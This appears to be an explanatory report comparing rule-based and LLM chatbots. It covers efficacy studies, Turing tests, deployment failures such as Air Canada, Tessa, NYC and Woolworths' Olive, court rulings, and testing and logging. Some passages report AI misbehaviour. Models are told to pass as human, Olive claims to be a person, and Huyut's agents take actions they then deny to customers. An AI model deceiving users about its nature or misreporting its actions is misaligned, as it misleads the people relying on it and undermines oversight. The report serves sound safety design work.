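*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is a *meta-analysis* that combines the results of nine studies of rule-based chatbots and six of LLM chatbots. It measures each effect with Hedges' *g*, the difference between the average scores of the chatbot and control groups divided by the standard deviation of people's scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

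| Symptom and type of chatbot | Studies | Effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, rule-based | 8 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.51 |
| Depression, LLM | 3 | 0.41 | −0.73 to 1.55 |
| Anxiety, rule-based | 8 | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.37 |
| Anxiety, LLM | 5 | 0.71 | −0.33 to 1.76 |

Only the effect of rule-based chatbots on depression is statistically significant. The estimate for LLM chatbots is higher, but it comes from three studies and is so imprecise that they could be very helpful or quite harmful. The results therefore do not show that only rule-based chatbots relieve depression. Du and colleagues found no significant difference between the two types for either symptom.

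The comparison is also indirect, since each study compared a chatbot with its own control group and not with the other type of chatbot. For example, an LLM chatbot that beats a waiting list by 0.4 could be less effective than a rule-based one that beats a self-help book by 0.25. If the book itself beats a waiting list by 0.3, the rule-based chatbot would beat the waiting list by about 0.55. This problem affects Du and colleagues' data, in which three of the five LLM studies on anxiety used care from a human as the control, while most of the rule-based studies used a book or no treatment. The patients, countries and lengths of treatment differed too.

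*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials with nearly 30,000 participants, mostly aged 15 to 39. Only three of the chatbots generated text, while eighteen were rule-based and ten selected replies from a database. Across all types, chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 standard deviations compared with controls. The generative ones had the largest average effect on overall distress, but their effect on depression was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A single trial can also change the results substantially. When Feng and colleagues left one of the three generative trials out of their analysis of negative emotions, the share of variation between trials that chance could not explain fell from 83% to 0%.

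Feng and colleagues excluded any trial whose control group used another chatbot. This made the remaining trials easier to combine but ruled out direct comparisons between chatbots, such as the one with Woebot. Neither meta-analysis treated harm as an outcome, and Du and colleagues also excluded people at risk of suicide. Both literature searches ended in 2025, and later models may have different effects.

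Users' comments about these chatbots are clearer than the symptom scores. In ten of Feng and colleagues' 31 trials, people complained about repetitive or rigid conversation, and in six they complained that the chatbot could not handle unexpected replies. In *It happened to be the perfect thing*, an interview study, 19 people who already used generative AI for their mental health described feeling deeply understood and enjoying role-play and other flexible exercises. They also valued constant availability and a lack of judgement, which users of rule-based chatbots had praised earlier. The interviews probably missed people who had stopped using generative AI because they found it useless, and feeling better understood does not necessarily reduce symptoms.

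### Who seems human

In a Turing test, a judge chats by text and tries to tell a person from a program. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) used the version in which the judge talks to both at the same time and then picks the person. If judges could not tell them apart, they would pick the program as the person in half the games. Jones and Bergen ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes with 284 participants, and included ELIZA to check that judges could recognise a weak opponent.

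| Program | Share of games in which judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

All the LLMs had instructions to convince the judge that they were human. The persona prompt also told them to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Adding the persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, so a prompt can greatly change a model's manner. In a replication with 15-minute games, GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games and ELIZA won 17%, so judges still failed to recognise the newer model when they had more time.

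ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o, although GPT-4o can answer a far wider range of questions. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. Judges were comparing each partner with their own idea of how people and programs behave, which changes as people get used to new programs. ELIZA's results have been steady so far. In two earlier tests, where judges talked to only one partner at a time, they took ELIZA for a person 22% of the time. The best version of GPT-3.5 reached 20% in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), and GPT-4 reached 54% in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). Judges in the 2024 test recognised real people as human about two-thirds of the time, so GPT-4 was still less convincing than a person.

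The Turing test does not measure correctness and can penalise it. Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a partner to be human because it did not know something, so an LLM has to hide some of its knowledge to win. It also has to make false statements about itself. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models".

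Seeming human is useful for Lilobot because volunteers need to practise on something that behaves like a child. But when someone asks a medical question, a chatty, slangy reply might make a wrong answer easier to believe. Jones and Bergen did not test whether judges would have acted on the programs' replies.

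## Deploying the two kinds of system safely

People spend money and make health decisions based on the replies of deployed chatbots. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. The airline refused because it doesn't accept such claims after the trip.

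### An airline's responsibility for its chatbot

Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal considered whether the airline had committed negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the statement was false or misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, that relying on it was reasonable, and that this reliance caused a loss.

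Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies. The reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest for interest and fees. The airline had also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal did not settle whether such terms could protect another company.

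The decision doesn't establish that the chatbot hallucinated, although commentators often present the case as an example of AI hallucination, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) does. The tribunal noted that Air Canada had given no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The reply named a refund form, gave an exact deadline and contained a working link, which fits a stored answer written by someone who had misunderstood the policy. When Moffatt complained, an employee wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, which would also be easy with stored text. This doesn't prove that the chatbot was rule-based, but it does mean that the case isn't evidence about neural generation. The case is still good evidence about who is responsible for a false reply.

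The support bot at Cursor, a company that makes programming software, is a clearer example of invented output. In April 2025 it told a developer that each subscription covered only one device. PYMNTS reports that co-founder Michael Truell had to correct this publicly because no such policy existed.

### Tessa before and after generation

Tessa was a chatbot for women at risk of an eating disorder. Psychologists wrote its replies, and the company X2AI, later known as Cass, ran it. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when 2,409 people used the rule-based version.

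Some of the approved sentences were harmful in context. Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one answered that it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa praised her for recognising a moment of confidence. To a user who listed reasons for hating herself, it replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The team replaced most of the general praise with neutral sentences. It also used a classifier to judge whether a message was positive, negative or unsure, and wrote different replies for each. After making many of these changes, the team reviewed 26,305 lines of user comments and found only a few minor errors. The reviewers belonged to the team that had written the replies and had no written standard for what counted as a problem, so they may have missed some.

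*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based because it used an AI algorithm to choose its replies, and cites Tessa's reply about great qualities as evidence. But Chan and colleagues describe that reply as a standard scripted one, and list the algorithm among the remedies. The algorithm could select the wrong reply, but it could not write a new one.

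According to Futurism, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) put the chatbot Tessa on its website in February 2022, and Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added generative AI to all its products later that year. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, told NPR that the change was a "systems upgrade" with an improved question-and-answer feature, and said that NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the association about the change and that it would not have agreed to it. NPR's report, carried by WYSU as *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), does not establish which account is correct.

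In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa, the chatbot of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa suggested losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and keeping a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA withdrew Tessa within 24 hours of receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

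Cass's precautions dealt with false information. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Rauws said that the generated answers drew only on authoritative sources and came with disclaimers. Tessa had also recommended seeing a healthcare provider. Maxwell herself thought that the advice might sound harmless to most people, and it could well have passed a check against a diet guide. It was dangerous because Tessa gave it to someone with an eating disorder, the kind of user the original authors had in mind when they wrote each sentence.

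An earlier complaint shows that an operator can lose track of its own scripts. In October 2022 another specialist, Monika Ostroff, reported that Tessa had urged her to replace unhealthy snacks with fruit. Rauws said that this text was scripted and did not involve generative AI, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the original team, denied that the team had written it. A record of who added each reply, and when, would have shown where the text came from.

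### Two public failures in 2026

New York City released a chatbot in 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules. Journalists who tested it the following year found that it approved illegal conduct, such as taking a share of employees' tips or refusing cash. The Associated Press reported that the city kept it online (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*). The news site The City (2024) found that officials had added a more prominent warning not to treat the answers as legal advice. Officials later corrected some answers and appeared to limit the questions it would accept.

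This didn't solve the problem. An audit by the New York City Comptroller (2026) concluded that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). That was about 22 months after the first report of illegal advice.

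In the same month, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths complained about its assistant, Olive. When one caller gave a date of birth, Olive began to talk about its mother, who it said was born in the same year. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) reports Woolworths' explanation that an employee had written the replies about birthdays several years earlier to make Olive more personal, and that the company had now removed them. Many readers would take such replies for an LLM's inventions. It is unclear whether the explanation also covers one user's report that Olive had claimed to be a real person and recalled its mother's angry voice.

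Olive also made pricing errors. In the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026), Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, attributes these to the LLM, which has no access to today's prices unless software connects it to a current database. His diagnosis is plausible, though it comes from outside the company. If it is right, Olive had both kinds of failure, and Woolworths needed a different remedy for each. The company could stop the birthday stories for good by deleting a template, but the model could still produce wrong prices after one was removed from a conversation.

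### What courts have required

The reasoning in Moffatt's case concerned the chatbot's purpose rather than its technology, so a template with an outdated refund rule would have made the airline just as liable as an LLM that invented one. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that English courts will reason similarly, although the decision does not bind them. It lists open questions, such as how much oversight of a generative chatbot is reasonable and which warnings are effective. It also reports that the UK regulator Ofcom may apply the Online Safety Act to some chatbots, depending on how they operate and how people use them.

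German courts have also held companies liable for false AI output about subjects other than their own services. According to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, a Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for publicly and falsely claiming that an association received government money. In June another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries and know not to trust them blindly.

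A Chinese court reached the opposite result. In June 2025, a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university for a sibling's application, and it gave the wrong location for a main campus. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reports that the chatbot insisted it was right and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan in damages. According to Sixth Tone, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim, partly because an AI has no legal standing.

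Air Canada sets its own refund policy and could easily have checked the reply to Moffatt against it, whereas Liang asked a general chatbot about a campus its provider did not run. The technology also mattered in Hangzhou. The law firm Gowling WLG describes a fault-based framework for generative AI that is strict about illegal content and more lenient about accuracy. If an employee had written the promise of 100,000 yuan into a template, the company would have found it much harder to argue that nobody had intended it.

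A chatbot can cause legal trouble even when everything it says is true. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a customer may use the chat window to dispute a payment or exercise another legal right. If the software does not forward the message to the right department, the company may miss a deadline. A company that measures only the accuracy of replies would not find this error.

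### Four questions for choosing a design

When deciding which parts of a system to fix in advance, a designer can consider how bad an error would be, whether a person or program can check for it before it takes effect, whether the operator can undo it, and how varied the users' messages will be. Errors that are severe, or that nobody can check for or undo, are a reason to fix more of the system's behaviour. Varied messages are a reason to let a neural network interpret them, though not necessarily to let it decide what the system does next.

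| | Refund | Medication question | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is an error? | Usually a loss of money | Possibly fatal | Usually minor |
| Can it be checked first? | Mostly, against the booking and the rules | Only with medical knowledge of the person | Rarely |
| Can it be undone? | Usually, if someone notices | Not after the person has acted | Often, in the next message |
| How varied are the messages? | Many wordings, few requests | Many drugs, conditions and combinations | Almost without limit |

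For the refund, the airline can use the strict design from the example of the passenger whose mother was ill, with a fixed question about any fact that decides the outcome. It can also make errors easier to undo by holding refunds above $500 until the next morning, which gives an employee time to read the original message. A customer who is wrongly refused may believe the refusal and never write again, so refusals should give the reason and offer a review by a person.

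The medication question needs a much narrower system. Code can offer reviewed answers to a fixed list of common questions and send everything else to a pharmacist, or to an emergency number if the user reports symptoms. An LLM may help to recognise the question, but it should not compose the advice. As the Siri alarm showed, the system must first recognise that a question is dangerous. Dinan and colleagues suggest that it could then, for example, consult a human expert.

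Casual chat suits neural generation, because no designer can write enough replies and most errors are harmless. The system still needs a safety classifier and separate replies for a crisis, because a chat may not stay casual. A user who has been discussing films may mention that she has taken twice her usual dose of sleeping pills. The four questions then have different answers within the same conversation, so the designer has to apply them to each kind of request, and also to the component that sorts the requests. If the classification is uncertain, the system should treat the message as one about medication. Some users will get an unnecessary referral to a pharmacist, but this is much less harmful than treating a message about medication as casual chat.

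### When a rigid system fails to help

Strict designs can also harm users, though those harmed are harder to count. Before Tessa's withdrawal, when NEDA had not yet put the full version online, a Gizmodo reporter typed "I hate my body" and "I want to be thin so badly" into the public version and got no response to either. A helpline volunteer told KFF Health News that Tessa had answered common questions with unrelated links, and that she feared people would leave the site feeling misunderstood. Chan and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of people who develop an eating disorder receive treatment, so someone who gives up on a chatbot may have no other source of help.

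We can compare the two kinds of harm with an invented example. Suppose a service has 6,000 conversations a day. A rigid system fails to help in 30% of them and gives a wrong answer in 0.1%. A neural system fails to help in 5% and gives a wrong answer in 1%.

| Each day | Rigid system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| People it fails to help | 1,800 | 300 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | 60 |

The neural system helps 1,500 more people and gives 54 more wrong answers. If a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a failure to help, the neural system does less harm in total when

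$$54L < 1500, \qquad L < 27.8.$$

For questions about a shop's opening hours, *L* is probably well below 28, because a wrong answer means a wasted trip and no answer means a telephone call. For drug doses, it could be in the thousands. A rigid system is a much stronger option when staff can help the people it fails. If staff answer most of them within minutes, so that each failure does only a fifth of the harm, the neural system is better only when a wrong answer does less than 5.6 times the harm of an unassisted failure.

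Designers in this field still choose rule-based systems. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, a 2026 study of one such chatbot in ordinary use, found high satisfaction and improvements in anxiety and body image within sessions. These results come from users who answered a survey, and people who left in frustration are unlikely to have answered it. The study therefore shows that many users can find a rule-based chatbot acceptable, but it doesn't measure how many users the chatbot failed.

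### Testing before release

Dinan and colleagues compare safety checks for chatbots to a programmer's unit tests, which can reveal particular errors but cannot prove that there are none. A team can check every route through a dialogue flow, but it has to rely on samples for generated text. If 300 realistic test conversations contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, by the same calculation as for the Woebot trial. At 6,000 conversations a day, roughly the volume that the call-centre company Observe.AI reports for its orchestrated agents, that rate would mean 60 errors a day. To support a claim of less than one error a day, the team would need about 18,000 test conversations without an error.

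The choice of test cases matters as much as their number, because easy cases can make a system look more reliable than it is. In the first trial of his simulated bank, Huyut used a short rulebook, told the agents how many days had passed, and let each customer write only once. The agents handled at least 97% of cases correctly in every set-up. He then lengthened the rulebook to 40 sections, gave calendar dates, combined requests, and added a second message in which the customer argued with any correct refusal. The success rate fell to between 87% and 92%, the range reported in his main results.

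His cases also concentrate on the edges of each rule. For a 14-day right to withdraw from a loan, customers had signed 5, 13, 14, 15 or 30 days earlier. For fee refunds, some requests were just under the limit, some were just over it, and others combined two fees that exceeded it only when added together. Airline testers could do the same with tickets bought 23 and 25 hours ago. They should also run each case several times, as when measuring Pass^k.

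A team also has to test the complete system, not just the model. One of Huyut's four models, qwen3.8-flash-next, was the most compliant when a second copy of it reviewed its actions and messages, with 93.6% of cases correct. It was the least compliant, at 82.1%, when it had to search for the rules instead of having them in its prompt. The differences between models with adjacent rankings could be due to chance, but the drop within this one model was too large for that. Across all the models, adding the reviewer reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of conversations, in cases that Huyut had made difficult on purpose. It did not cause more wrongful refusals, but it required about 1.8 times as much input text.

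Any change to a system makes earlier test results less reliable. Tessa's scripts had gone through months of review, but the review did not cover the question-and-answer feature that Cass added later. An operator that buys a chatbot should therefore have a contract that prevents the supplier from changing the model, prompt or features without notice and new tests. Old templates also need retesting when a company puts an LLM around them. Nobody seems to have considered Olive's birthday stories a serious enough problem to remove them until customers began to complain in 2026.

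### Logs and daily review

A useful log contains the user's messages, the replies, every command and lookup result, and the versions of the model, prompt and rules in use. Without the commands, reviewers would miss the actions that Huyut's agents took but denied to customers. The log holds private and sometimes very sensitive information, so the operator has to restrict access to it and decide how long to keep it.

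Reviewing a scripted system's conversations takes surprisingly little time. Chan and colleagues read more than 150,000 lines in at most 60 hours over six months, or less than a second and a half per line. This was possible only because the reviewers already knew Tessa's scripted lines and could concentrate on the users' replies. With an LLM, every reply is new. If each of 6,000 daily conversations has ten messages and a reviewer spends five seconds on each message, a full review takes about 83 hours a day.

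Most operators will therefore read a sample. A team that reads 300 random conversations a day can expect to find about three errors daily if the true rate is 1%. If an error affects one conversation in 1,000, the team has only a 26% chance of seeing it on a given day, even though it harms six customers daily. Over five days the chance rises to 78%. The team needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, but it should also read every conversation in which a user complained, a checker blocked an action or the system detected a crisis.

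When reviewers find an error, the operator has to work out who else received it. This is simple with templates. If Air Canada's reply had been a stored template, a search for its exact words would have listed every passenger who saw it. An LLM may express the same false rule in hundreds of ways, so a search for one sentence finds only some of the affected customers. The operator can search for conversations about the same topic and use another model to sort them, but that model will also make mistakes.

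### Handover and withdrawal

A system should transfer the conversation to a person when the user asks for one, when it has failed to understand twice in a row, when a case exceeds a set limit, or when a message suggests danger. Code can enforce the first three fairly easily once the system has recognised the request. The person who takes over needs the original messages and database records, not only the model's summary, which may be as wrong as GPT-5's note about the supposed Gold member.

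Handing a conversation over to a person works only if someone is available. If 5% of 6,000 daily conversations each need ten minutes with a person, the operator needs 50 hours of staff time a day, including enough cover at night if the chatbot runs then. NEDA was closing its telephone helpline while promoting Tessa as a resource, although Thompson later said these were separate decisions. When NEDA withdrew Tessa, users lost both the chatbot and the people who might have replaced it. An organisation that plans to save money by removing staff should first decide who will answer when the system cannot.

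The team should also decide in advance when to switch the system off. For a severe error, such as dangerous medical advice, one confirmed case is enough. For milder errors, the team can set a threshold. If it normally finds three errors in its daily sample of 300, it will find nine or more by chance on fewer than one day in 200, so nine is a reasonable trigger for an immediate investigation. Without such a rule, the decision is left to people who may have reasons to wait. Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, defended the city's chatbot by promising to fix it and to build the best system in the world.

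Withdrawing a chatbot is less disruptive if the operator can turn off generation separately. The delivery company DPD disabled its chatbot in January 2024 after a customer got it to swear and write a poem criticising the company. A system with a scripted mode could have kept tracking parcels. Returning Tessa to its scripts would have been less simple, because there was a dispute over who had written some of them. NEDA kept Tessa offline until the association and the original researchers could review all its content again.
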